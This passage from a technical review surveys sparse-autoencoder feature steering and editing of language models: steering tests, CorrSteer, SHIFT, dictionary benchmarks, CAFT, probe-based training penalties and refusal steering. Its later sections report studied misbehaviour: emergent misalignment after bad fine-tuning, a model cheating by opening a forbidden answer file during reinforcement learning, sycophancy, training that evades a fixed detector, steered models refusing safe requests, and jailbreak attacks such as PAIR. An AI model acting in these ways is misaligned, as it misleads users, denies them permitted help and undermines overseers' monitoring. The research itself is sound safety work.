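That step removes much of the appeal of SAEs for steering, because the editor now needs labelled data. Jørgensen and Hansen's procedure needs at least 50 tagged posts per concept and, for most forums, up to a day on a high-end GPU, including the steering tests. An editor with labelled examples could instead train a ReFT-r1 direction or LoRA matrices on them. Jørgensen and Hansen did not compare these options on the same tags. They also could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with a public collection of SAEs for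 that model. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and recommend it more for research than for deployed products.

### From the Golden Gate Bridge to the Eiffel Tower

One carefully chosen feature might still work as well as the Golden Gate Bridge feature did in Claude, despite the low averages over 500 concepts. An experimenter tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model, with the Eiffel Tower as the target. Public SAEs for the model had several features for the tower. In layer 15 of 32, only one clearly represented it. Its maximum activation in the SAE's training data was 4.77.

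Adding the feature's direction with a strength of 8 made the model answer "Who are you?" as a large metal structure. At 11, its answer was repetitive gibberish. But when asked for business ideas, the model didn't mention the tower until the strength reached 11, and at 8 its answer leaned at most slightly towards French food, so no single strength suited both prompts. Templeton and colleagues had clamped the bridge feature to ten times its maximum. The equivalent here would be nearly 48, but strengths above 20 almost always produced gibberish.

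The experimenter then tried a range of strengths on 50 prompts and had an open OpenAI model give the same three ratings as in AxBench. The best strength was about twice the feature's maximum activation. Strength can be expressed more generally as a fraction of the activation vector's length, which in this model roughly equals the layer number. At layer 15, the best strength was about half that length. The useful range was narrow, since weaker additions had almost no effect and somewhat stronger ones overwhelmed the model's own activations.

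| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 400 new prompts | Overall score |
|---|---|
| System prompt asking for a reference to the Eiffel Tower | 1.67 |
| One SAE feature at its best strength | 0.44 |

The steered model averaged 1.03 for including the concept, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency. A response with exactly those ratings would have an overall score of 1.0. The actual average was less than half that because success was uneven, and at least 56 percent of responses must have received a zero on at least one of the three ratings.

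Clamping the feature instead of adding its direction produced more references to the tower without making the text worse. By contrast, clamping lowered the average score in *AxBench* from 0.165 to 0.088. The two tests used different models and concepts, so neither supports a general rule. Sampling tokens less randomly and penalising repeated words reduced the gibberish and improved fluency. A fair comparison with prompting would use the same sampling settings and repetition penalty for the prompted model.

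Using more features helped much less. The experimenter found 19 features for the tower across the layers with SAEs, selected eight from the middle layers and used an automatic search to set a strength for each. Steering with two or all eight was only marginally better than with one. Fluency improved slightly, but references to the tower became slightly weaker. The features may be largely redundant, since some were active on the same passages, or the search may have missed the best combination because the ratings were noisy. Even with all these improvements, the steered model did worse than the one with a system prompt.

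This was a favourable case for SAE steering because the concept is concrete, a person had checked the feature, and the experimenter had tuned its strength over many prompts. The system prompt, by comparison, was only a few sentences long.

### Choosing features by results

A person can write "mention the Eiffel Tower" in a prompt, but it is less obvious what to write to make a model answer more questions correctly. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025), in *CorrSteer*, select features for such goals automatically. They let the model answer up to 4,000 questions and record whether each answer is right ($y = 1$) or wrong ($y = 0$), together with the highest activation $z_i$ of each feature over the tokens the model writes. They then compute the correlation

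$$r_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z_i, y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z_i)\,\mathrm{Var}(y)}}$$

and take the feature with the highest positive correlation in each layer. Its strength is its average activation when the model answers correctly. At run time, CorrSteer adds these directions at every token the model generates, without running the SAE. The whole procedure, including evaluation, took about nine minutes on one consumer graphics card.

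Cho and colleagues claim about the same accuracy as fine-tuning with fewer side effects. They measure side effects as the share of changed answers that went from right to wrong:

$$\mathrm{SER} = \frac{\text{answers made worse}}{\text{all answers changed}}$$

The table shows the three tests on which they also fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options.

| Test | Unsteered accuracy | CorrSteer | Fine-tuning | SER, CorrSteer | SER, fine-tuning |
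|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52.2% | 55.5% | 55.8% | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| MMLU-Pro | 30.4% | 30.9% | 35.3% | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| GSM8K | 54.4% | 40.3% | 47.0% | 0.74 | 0.65 |

The MMLU result supports the claim. CorrSteer corrected 697 wrong answers and made 182 correct answers wrong, for a net gain of 515. Fine-tuning corrected 1,616 and made 1,108 wrong, for a net gain of 508. The two methods reached about the same accuracy, but fine-tuning changed many more answers.

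The other tests give it less support. On MMLU-Pro, fine-tuning gained almost ten times as much accuracy as CorrSteer, with about equal side effects. On GSM8K, both methods made the model worse, and CorrSteer's accuracy had a standard deviation of 24 points between runs. Cho and colleagues write that CorrSteer has the lower ratio on every task, but on GSM8K that holds only for two more cautious variants. One uses a single feature, and the other tests each layer's feature on separate questions and keeps only those that help. The second variant left GSM8K accuracy almost unchanged, at 53.1 percent.

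Cho and colleagues also present the testing step as central to their method, in which they use correlation to find candidate features and intervention to check that those features cause the improvement. Yet the gains they highlight in the abstract, 3.3 points on MMLU and 27.1 points on refusing harmful requests, come from the variant that skips this check. The gain in refusals also comes with more wrongful refusals of safe requests, which rose from 2.4 to 21.9 percent at the default setting in a run where they varied the strength.

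Most of CorrSteer's gain on MMLU may come from giving answers in a valid format rather than from knowledge. Gemma-2-2B sometimes answers with something other than A, B, C or D, which counts as wrong. In one run, forcing it to choose one of the four letters raised accuracy from 52.2 to 55.4 percent without any steering, which is more than three quarters of the gain CorrSteer achieved in reaching 56.3 percent. Cho and colleagues reply that after they removed all the features related to formatting, the others still raised accuracy to 55.1 percent. But that is slightly less than forcing a letter achieves, and a feature labelled "medical" could also make a valid answer more likely.

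On MMLU-Pro, CorrSteer also raised accuracy more when the model could write anything (3.6 points) than when it had to pick one of the options (about half a point). On MMLU, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by only 0.3 points. Gemma's score didn't improve on SimpleQA, which asks for short facts without offering options. Cho and colleagues conclude from the SimpleQA result that steering amplifies behaviour the model already has and does not add knowledge.

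Careful feature selection matters. Adding one random feature per layer reduced MMLU accuracy to 6.3 percent, mainly because the model stopped giving valid answers. When it was forced to choose an answer letter, it scored 28.7 percent, close to guessing. A dense difference vector scored 55.1 percent on MMLU and CorrSteer 55.5, a gap within the variation between runs. But the dense vector did much worse than CorrSteer on the refusal tests, and on GSM8K it corrected none of the unsteered model's wrong answers and made 722 right ones wrong. SAE features therefore had an advantage over the dense vector outside multiple-choice questions, unlike in AxBench.

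Results on GSM8K show a limit of adding the same vector throughout an answer. Multi-step problems require different computations at different steps, and Cho and colleagues suggest varying the strength from token to token. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports a similar outcome from a small experiment that amplified three features in Gemma-3-12B, one at a time. All three had appeared to be linked to reasoning. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy fell from 26.7 percent to 20.0 percent with one feature and 10.0 percent with another, and did not change with the third. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, it fell from 37.9 percent to between 13.6 and 33.3 percent. The lowest figure is well below the 25 percent expected from guessing, which suggests that the model often failed to give a usable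 answer.

### Steering as a commercial product

Goodfire, which did the neuron research described earlier, offered feature steering as a service called Ember. It supported models including Llama 3.3 70B, which is far larger than the models in the tests above. According to Goodfire's *Quickstart*, a developer could search for relevant features, change them and save the result as a variant of the model. The developer didn't need an SAE or a machine large enough to run the model.

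Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* argued that programming with features could be significantly more powerful than prompting and fine-tuning alone. In February 2026 Goodfire added a notice to that post saying it had deprecated its SAE demo interface and its API. Companies drop products for many reasons, so this isn't evidence that steering failed technically. Goodfire's earlier list of users, which included the retailer Rakuten and the safety organisation Apollo Research, also doesn't show that any of them gave customers a steered model.

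## Removing cues and traits picked up in training

Prompting and fine-tuning usually work better than feature steering when an editor can describe the wanted behaviour or supply examples of it, but sometimes the examples are missing. Suppose a classifier is trained to identify professions from biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. It can learn to detect gender instead and still make no mistakes in training. Retraining it on biographies that include female professors and male nurses would fix the problem, but the developer may have none, or may not know that the classifier relies on gender.

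### SHIFT, step by step

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) designed SHIFT for this situation in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They used Bias in Bios, a dataset of biographies labeled by profession and gender. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. They also had SAEs for the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream at every layer.

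SHIFT begins by finding the features that the classifier uses. If $m$ is the classifier's loss on a biography, the effect of setting feature $i$ to zero is

$$m(f_i = 0) - m \;\approx\; -f_i\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}$$

The right-hand side extrapolates from the gradient, so one backward pass gives an estimate for every feature. Marks and colleagues used a more accurate version that combines gradients at ten points between the feature's actual value and zero. They kept the 67 features with large effects.

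A person then reads the passages where each feature is most active and the tokens whose probabilities change most when that feature is turned off. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to profession, including some that promote female-associated words in biographies of women, and set those 55 to zero. An optional last step trains the classifier further on the same lopsided biographies, with the features still off, to restore accuracy lost in the ablation.

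The table shows results on a balanced set, with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. A classifier that ignores gender should agree with the gender labels half the time.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Agreement with gender | Accuracy on the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
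| 55 features chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The classifier gives one answer per biography, so its accuracy on people who break the training pattern can be calculated from the first two columns. If $P$ is profession accuracy and $G$ is agreement with gender, accuracy is $P + G - 0.5$ on male professors and female nurses, and $P - G + 0.5$ on female professors and male nurses. Before editing, the classifier was correct on 99 percent of the first pair of groups and 25 percent of the second. SHIFT changed those figures to 93 and 85 percent, and further training raised them to 95 and 91.

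SHIFT with further training therefore nearly matched a classifier that had the missing data. It also outperformed an edit to neurons, even though Marks and colleagues picked the neurons using the balanced data. They gave up on having a person pick them because almost none were interpretable. This doesn't refute Cammarata's claims about MLP neurons, since "neuron" here means any single dimension of the model's activations, including the residual stream.

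The task suited the method in two ways. First, anyone reading the features would recognise gender as a suspicious cue, but they could easily miss an unfamiliar one. Second, the classifier had only one task, so there were no others to harm by removing 55 of the 67 features it relied on, which is a broad edit. A chatbot that lost its features for female-associated words would write worse about women.

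Later work made modest improvements. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that SAEs specialised for the subject raised profession accuracy by 1.7 percent. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a faster way to find the features. On three language models, this method reached about the same accuracy as SHIFT while using fewer features.

### Two tests for dictionaries

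Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into an automatic test called spurious correlation removal (SCR). They train a linear probe on data where two labels coincide, such as profession and gender, and a second probe to predict the unwanted label. They then set to zero the features with the most influence on the second probe, usually 20 of them, and test the first probe on balanced data without retraining it. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that the ablation recovers:

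$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{ideal}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the wanted label. The SHIFT result without further training would have an SCR score of $(88.5 - 61.9)/(93.0 - 61.9)$, or 0.86. SCR measures whether a dictionary keeps gender separate from profession. But because it uses gender labels to choose the features, it doesn't measure whether a person could have spotted the cue.

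Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to data without a misleading cue. Karvonen and colleagues train one probe for each of several classes, such as dentist, attorney and architect. They remove the features most relevant to class $i$ and measure every probe again. If $A_j$ is the original accuracy of probe $j$ and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after the removal, then

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname{mean}_{i}\left(A_i - A_{i,i}\right) - \operatorname{mean}_{i \neq j}\left(A_j - A_{i,j}\right)$$

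*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) states the score as the drop for the targeted probes minus the drop for the others. If removing the dentist features makes the dentist probe drop 25 points and the other probes drop 2 points on average, dentist contributes 0.23 to the score.

Both tests use zero ablation because it is a stricter test than clamping. Clamping a few of a concept's features to extreme enough values can change behaviour even if the dictionary spreads the concept over many more, but setting features to zero removes the concept only if all of its features are included.

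Matryoshka SAEs scored best on both tests in Gemma-2-2B at the usual sparsity of 40 to 200 active features per token, although they reconstructed activations slightly less well than some other designs. Most other designs scored worse on SCR as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. The Gemma Scope dictionaries also scored worse on SCR and TPP as they grew from 16,000 to a million features. Farrell and colleagues had hoped that larger dictionaries would make edits more precise, but these results suggest the opposite. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a larger dictionary splits one concept among many narrow features, so any small set captures less of it. For most designs, removing more features did not eliminate the decline.

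These rankings are not very reliable. The Matryoshka advantage on SCR disappeared in Pythia-160M, a smaller model, and TPP, unlike SCR, gave higher scores to dictionaries with over 400 active features per token. SAEs trained on a network with random weights also scored higher on TPP than SAEs trained on the same network after training. Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing TPP between models, since probes on the random network start from much lower accuracy. Still, a high score evidently doesn't require features that represent anything the model has learned. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) calls current benchmarks on language models too noisy to tell improved SAE designs apart.

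### A persona behind emergent misalignment

Training can also give a model a trait that nobody intended. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced it at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. A model trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

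To find the cause, Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They gave 44 prompts that tend to bring out bad behaviour to the model before and after fine-tuning, and ranked features by how much their average activation rose. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers.

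The most effective of the ten features was a "toxic persona" feature. In pretraining texts it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine represent sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns to represent such characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens these representations because they make those answers more likely.

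Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with one feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, and steering in the opposite direction brought misaligned models almost back to their original rates of misaligned answers. This is among the best evidence that a single feature can control a broad trait.

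However, steering also made some answers incoherent, so Wang and colleagues used the strongest setting that kept incoherent answers to 10 percent or less. The trait also has several parts. The toxic persona feature increased advice to break the law but not factual errors, while the "sarcasm/satire" feature did increase factual errors. No single feature produced the same mix of bad behaviours as any of the fine-tuned models.

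Ordinary fine-tuning repaired the model with very little data. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had been trained on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. (That makes 140 examples, though the paper gives 120 in one place and 200 in another.) Misaligned answers fell to 0.1 percent, which was one ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5 percent, even though the advice was unrelated to the code that had caused the misalignment.

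Retraining is therefore the better repair for this fault. Correct answers are easy to obtain, the finished model needs no SAE, and nobody has to train one with 2.1 million features first. However, some behaviours in a broader set of tests had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues caution that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to repair.

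The features were more useful for diagnosis. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the score on the misalignment test was still zero. Misalignment appeared only when bad data made up 25 percent of the health set or 75 percent of the code set. A developer watching the feature could have corrected the data before the model misbehaved.

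### Keeping a concept out of fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to prevent the trait from forming. An editor chooses unwanted directions in advance, and CAFT removes them from the activations throughout training. If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions, each activation vector becomes

$$h' = (I - V V^{\top})\,h$$

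Unlike zero ablation, this leaves nothing along the chosen directions. It also changes what the model learns. The gradient passes back through the same projection,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h} = (I - V V^{\top})\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h'}$$

so training gets no signal to move $h$ along the removed directions and has to fit the examples some other way. The finished model runs without the projection.

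Casademunt and colleagues reported that CAFT cut misaligned answers about tenfold in models fine-tuned on insecure code, without changing the training data or reducing performance on the fine-tuning task. CRISP also uses features during fine-tuning, but it trains the model to stop activating them, whereas CAFT removes them from the model's activations during training.

CAFT can take its directions from an SAE or from principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. Both reduced misalignment, so the benefit doesn't depend on having an SAE. Principal components can be computed from stored activations alone, which avoids training an SAE when a model has no public one. However, a person has to decide which directions are unwanted, and a direction chosen for its variance can mix several concepts. In SAEBench, a language model could describe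 SAE features significantly better than principal components. This advantage should matter most when the unwanted concept is subtle and accounts for little of the variance.

The projection has a weakness of its own. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, analysed it in a small linear model, where an encoder $W$ feeds a projection $P$ and then an output vector $w$. If $\delta$ is the prediction error on input $x$, gradient descent changes the encoder by

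$$\dot{W} = -(P w)\; \mathbb{E}[\delta\, x]^{\top}$$

Training leaves the old encoding of the unwanted cue unchanged, because $Pw$ has no component along the removed directions. But as long as the cue would help reduce the error, the model learns a new encoding of it along $Pw$, the direction the output already depends on.

Fel and colleagues saw a related effect in an image classifier trained to tell landbirds from waterbirds in images where the background always matched the bird. They projected out the background at a middle layer while training the whole network. Afterwards, a detector using the original direction did no better than chance, but a nonlinear detector could still find the background. CAFT may have avoided this in the misalignment experiments because a model can learn to write insecure code without a villainous persona. The risk is greater with a cue like the background, which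 predicts the right answer every time.

### Rewarding a model for how it reaches an answer

Fel and colleagues work at Goodfire, which had dropped its feature-steering service earlier in the year. Their method, published in November 2026, also acts during training, and it changes the weights. Most of their experiments use linear probes or differences between average activations, but SAE features are central to two of them. In one, they used features for parts of a dog's face to train an image classifier to rely on the tongue when it was visible and on the ears otherwise. The other experiment closely resembles SHIFT.

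The task was to recognise a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest drain, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead. Fel and colleagues used 1,152 training images in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and nobody else did. They trained an SAE with 12,288 features on the activations of a medical image model and kept the 120 features that best separated the two groups. Claude Opus 5.5 then scored each feature on whether it marked something other than evidence of disease, which a person does in SHIFT. It flagged features for drains, heart monitor leads, printed text and image borders.

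From the flagged features they derived a direction $v$, or several, and penalised the classifier for relying on it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial z}\cdot v\right)^2 (z \cdot v)^2\right]$$

Here $z$ is the activation vector and $s$ is the classifier's score. The product inside the average estimates how much of the score comes from the component along $v$. The penalty can fall to zero while the activations still represent the drain, as long as the score doesn't depend on it.

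Accuracy on the worst group was 33.3 percent with ordinary training and 56.0 percent with training on balanced data. Several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded 56.0 percent. This is promising for a cue that no person had to name, but each test group had only 25 patients, so a single patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Also, although Claude saw no drain labels, Fel and colleagues used its features to sort 600 images that they had already balanced for drains and disease. Marks and colleagues did not give SHIFT such a set.

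Some faults are hard to fix by cleaning the data. Sycophancy, the tendency to give in when a user objects, rose sharply when the open model OLMo 3 was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, though a language model classified fewer than 1 percent of the answers as sycophantic. Filtering the data hardly helped. A reliance penalty using a direction for sycophancy kept it near its earlier level and preserved the gains from training. The method worked in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

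In another experiment, Fel and colleagues penalised cheating during reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and learns from a reward. Qwen3.5-9B had to solve arithmetic puzzles and could access a forbidden answer file. The researchers scored each attempt with a cheating detector and subtracted that score from the reward.

| Training on the puzzles | Opened the answer file | Solved honestly | Opened the file in a new chess task | Solved chess honestly |
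|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 15% | not reported | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary reward | 100% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| Reward minus the internal score | close to 0% | 96–98% | at most 0.4% | 48–71% |

Removing the attempts that involved cheating, the counterpart of cleaning the data, worked in only one of three runs. The chess results suggest that the model learned something more general from the penalty than avoiding one file, although the new task also had a forbidden file containing the solution.

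A third experiment shows a clearer side effect. Training Mistral-7B with an internal harmfulness score as the entire reward cut its score on a test of harmful requests from 0.70 to 0.01. Preference training, which used answers chosen by a separate judge, cut it only to 0.25. But training on the internal score also reduced the share of safe requests that the model answered from 98 to 80 percent, and to 67 percent on safe requests not used to choose the settings. Preference training kept these shares at 92 and 91 percent.

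Training against a detector can also make it less accurate. In the puzzle experiment, the detector's accuracy at recognising forbidden actions fell from 98 to 57 percent when gradients could flow through its score, because training could then alter the activations it reads. Accuracy stayed between 87 and 90 percent when the score only adjusted the reward. A newly trained linear detector recovered 97 to 98 percent in every case, so the information was still in the activations, but not where the original detector looked for it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a worse outcome when the detector stays fixed, since the training loss can reach zero while the model still complies with harmful requests. Updating the detectors throughout training made the models safer.

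All of these models are small, roughly a three-hundredth of the size of frontier systems according to Booth's TIME article, *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. The article quotes Naomi Saphra of Boston University, who thinks the work could be a breakthrough but says its practical use will depend partly on whether the gains justify the human effort of identifying and interpreting a model's internal patterns.

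## Side effects and their causes

When Fel and colleagues rewarded Mistral-7B for scoring low on an internal measure of harmfulness, the model also began to refuse safe requests. Amplifying a refusal feature at run time has the same side effect. It can also make a model worse at arithmetic, which is harder to explain. The remedy depends on the cause. An editor who picked the wrong feature needs a different one, but a good feature may only need a weaker adjustment or a rule for when to adjust it.

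### A push on every token

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more harmful requests. They trained a TopK SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after the model's sixth layer. They asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and recorded which features were active while it refused. Only 52 were active on at least two tokens. They clamped each of these to 12 on 250 safe and unsafe prompts from Wild Guard and chose feature 22373, which raised refusals of unsafe prompts the most.

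The main test clamped this feature at 10 or 12 on every token. Another test applied the clamp only when a separate classifier flagged the prompt as unsafe. TruthfulQA, in the table, tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| | Unedited | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 | Clamped to 12 on flagged prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 85.9% |
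| Safe prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 9.1% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 66.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% | 65.7% |
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 84.7% |

As expected, a model steered towards refusal turns down more safe requests. The steered model also scored lower on MMLU and GSM8K because it gave more wrong answers; O'Brien and colleagues found no benchmark question that it refused. On MMLU, it chose option C far more often than before, and its accuracy fell in every group of subjects, including mathematics.

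Clamping itself may cause some of the side effects. Clamping a feature upwards changes the activation vector most on inputs where the feature is normally off. If the feature is normally active on harmful requests, an always-on clamp therefore disturbs a maths problem more than a request for bomb-making instructions.

To check whether refusal caused the drop in benchmark scores, O'Brien and colleagues clamped a feature for Western philosophy instead. This could lower the scores even more than clamping the refusal feature. The steered model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles, and when a user asked how to end a mobile subscription, it discussed Kant's idea of the self. In the test on 250 prompts, its refusal rate was 30 percent on safe prompts and 34 percent on unsafe ones, compared with 6 and 58 percent without steering. The automatic judge probably misclassified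 some digressions as refusals.

Applying the clamp only to flagged prompts removed most of the damage and kept nearly three quarters of the gain in refusals. DSG similarly preserved MMLU scores by using a classifier to decide when to suppress hazardous knowledge. Both approaches depend on the classifier, so an attacker who disguises a request well enough to get past it avoids the edit.

An editor could instead try to confine the edit by multiplying the feature's activation, which has no effect where the encoder's value is zero. O'Brien and colleagues tried this too. A factor of 100 left MMLU accuracy at 67.7 percent but raised refusals of safe prompts from 21.6 to 32.8 percent on XSTest, a set that includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. A factor of 500 cut accuracy to 31.1 percent on GSM8K and 1.8 percent on MMLU. The MMLU score is far below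 what guessing would give, so the model must have mostly stopped giving usable answers.

The encoder therefore gives the refusal feature some value on ordinary exam questions, though the value is probably tiny, since it takes large scaling factors to do harm. Farrell and colleagues' feature for natural selection was also weakly active on text that its label doesn't cover. Scaling a feature can't keep an edit within one topic if the feature is weakly active on almost all text.

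### Traits that move together

Steering a feature can also change behaviour that its label doesn't mention, even at strengths that leave the model's general abilities intact. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports tests of 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet, most of them related to social bias or politics. The researchers multiplied each feature's direction by a steering factor from −20 to 20 and added the result to the activations. At factors between −5 and 5, accuracy on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions, stayed close to normal for all 29 features.

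One feature was labeled "Gender bias awareness". Raising its factor from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10 percent and its age bias score by 13 percent on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of nine kinds of stereotype. A reader couldn't tell from the label whether amplifying the feature would make the model more or less biased, or that it would also affect age bias.

Political features had larger side effects. Over the same range, a feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points and the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, although it did not seem to be active on text about immigration. A feature for the idea that immigrants take jobs raised the share of anti-immigration answers by only 3.9 points. An editor who chose between the two by reading the passages where each is active would have picked the less effective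 one for controlling answers on immigration.

The two opinions may move together because the model has learned from people's writing that the same people often hold both. Prompts can test this explanation because they don't involve the SAE. *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024) gives the results of telling the model what to think about abortion.

| View of abortion in the prompt | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
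|---|---|---|
| Strongly for abortion rights | 13.1% | 40.9% |
| Generally for abortion rights | 12.8% | 16.3% |
| Mixed | 46.5% | 34.2% |
| Generally against abortion | 83.0% | 51.5% |
| Strongly against abortion | 68.1% | 48.5% |

Changing the prompt from "generally for" abortion rights to "generally against" raised anti-abortion answers by 70 points and anti-immigration answers by 35, so the side effect was 50 percent of the intended effect. With the feature, it was 43 percent. This similarity suggests that much of the spillover comes from associations in the model and that a better dictionary wouldn't remove it. The prompts' effects were also erratic, as the prompt strongly in favour of abortion rights produced more anti-immigration answers than the mixed one.

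Some side effects are beneficial. A feature for presenting multiple perspectives tended to lower bias scores in all nine BBQ categories, including a 17 percent fall for age, without reducing the model's accuracy on the test. A feature for neutrality also lowered bias but may have slightly reduced accuracy. Anthropic sampled only ten answers per question, so small differences between features are unreliable.

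### Strengths outside the normal range

Claude's accuracy fell sharply when the steering factor was below −5 or above 5. At a factor of 5, the gender feature made the model complete a sentence about a nurse with "she" and then comment on women in nursing. At 12, the model no longer continued the sentence and instead produced rambling text about men becoming elementary school teachers.

The limit was about the same for all 29 features, whatever they represented, so the size of the push seems to matter more than its meaning. Part of the reason may be that most current transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each block reads it. Suppose the original activation vector has length $r$ and an edit adds a vector of length $s$ at right angles to it. After rescaling, the original content keeps only this fraction of its strength:

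$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + s^2}}$$

The fraction is 89 percent when $s$ is half of $r$, 71 percent when they are equal and 45 percent when $s$ is twice $r$. Every later block then receives a weaker version of whatever else the model had computed at that token. This may be why the stronger pushes in the Eiffel Tower experiment produced gibberish. A large push can also create combinations of activations that never occurred in training, which Anthropic calls "ungrammatical", and later layers may respond to these unpredictably.

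The useful range of clamp values can be narrow. O'Brien and colleagues repeated their experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with another refusal feature. Clamping it to 1.5 raised refusals of unsafe prompts from 59.8 to 72.8 percent, lowered MMLU by 2.4 points and did not hurt GSM8K. Clamping it to 3 raised refusals to 82.2 percent, but GSM8K fell from 78.9 to 7.1 percent. MMLU fell much less, to 53.1 percent. A GSM8K answer takes several written steps, so clamping at every token has more chances to cause an error.

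The strength an editor needs also depends on the task. One kind of attack appends an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. In Phi-3 Mini, clamping two refusal features to 4 cut this attack's success rate from 54 to 13 percent and lowered MMLU by 3 points. Against PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, clamping feature 22373 to 4 reduced the success rate only from 91 to 87 percent. Reducing it to 10 percent required a clamp of 12, the setting that severely lowered benchmark scores.

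Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, found similar damage with Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that turns a description such as "be funny" into changes to several features. They asked two Llama models to reason through 171 MMLU questions in 14 styles, and GPT-4o mini rated the coherence of each answer from 1 to 5. Steering Llama 8B to be humorous reduced its accuracy from 64.1 to 32.2 percent and left its coherence at 1.4. Steering it to be concise reduced accuracy only to 60.8 percent.

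The damage was greatest for styles that rarely appear in exam answers. Those styles may need stronger steering, which could explain the damage, but Sprejer and colleagues used the strengths that Auto Steer chose and did not trace the cause inside the model. They also counted an answer as wrong if it lacked the required answer tag, as incoherent answers often did. Some of the accuracy may therefore have been lost because the model failed to finish its answers, not because it lost knowledge.

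Replacing the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction is a separate source of damage. Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that this hurts GPT-2's predictions more than using a random vector equally far from the original. Later layers rely on the part the reconstruction omits more than its size suggests, so that part is evidently not just noise.

Chaudhary and Geiger's tests on GPT-2 showed that the effect of reconstruction error varies between SAEs. In Phi-3 Mini, reconstruction alone lowered MMLU from 68.8 to 66.5 percent, while TruthfulQA and GSM8K scores rose slightly. O'Brien and colleagues added the error back when they steered, so it can't explain the collapse at a clamp of 12. It might explain the small MMLU loss that remained when they steered only flagged prompts. They describe the SAE as switched off for safe prompts, but the MMLU and GSM8K scores were closer to the reconstruction's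 than to the original model's.

### The same edit in later layers

Even an edit that is small and preserves the reconstruction error can have different effects in different contexts. Zero ablation of feature $j$ always moves the activation vector along the same line, $v_j$. For a small change, the effect on the model's output scores is roughly

$$\Delta \approx -f_j(h)\; J(h)\, v_j$$

where the matrix $J(h)$ describes how the scores respond to a change at that point. $J(h)$ depends on the rest of the text, so the same $v_j$ can make different words more likely in different prompts.

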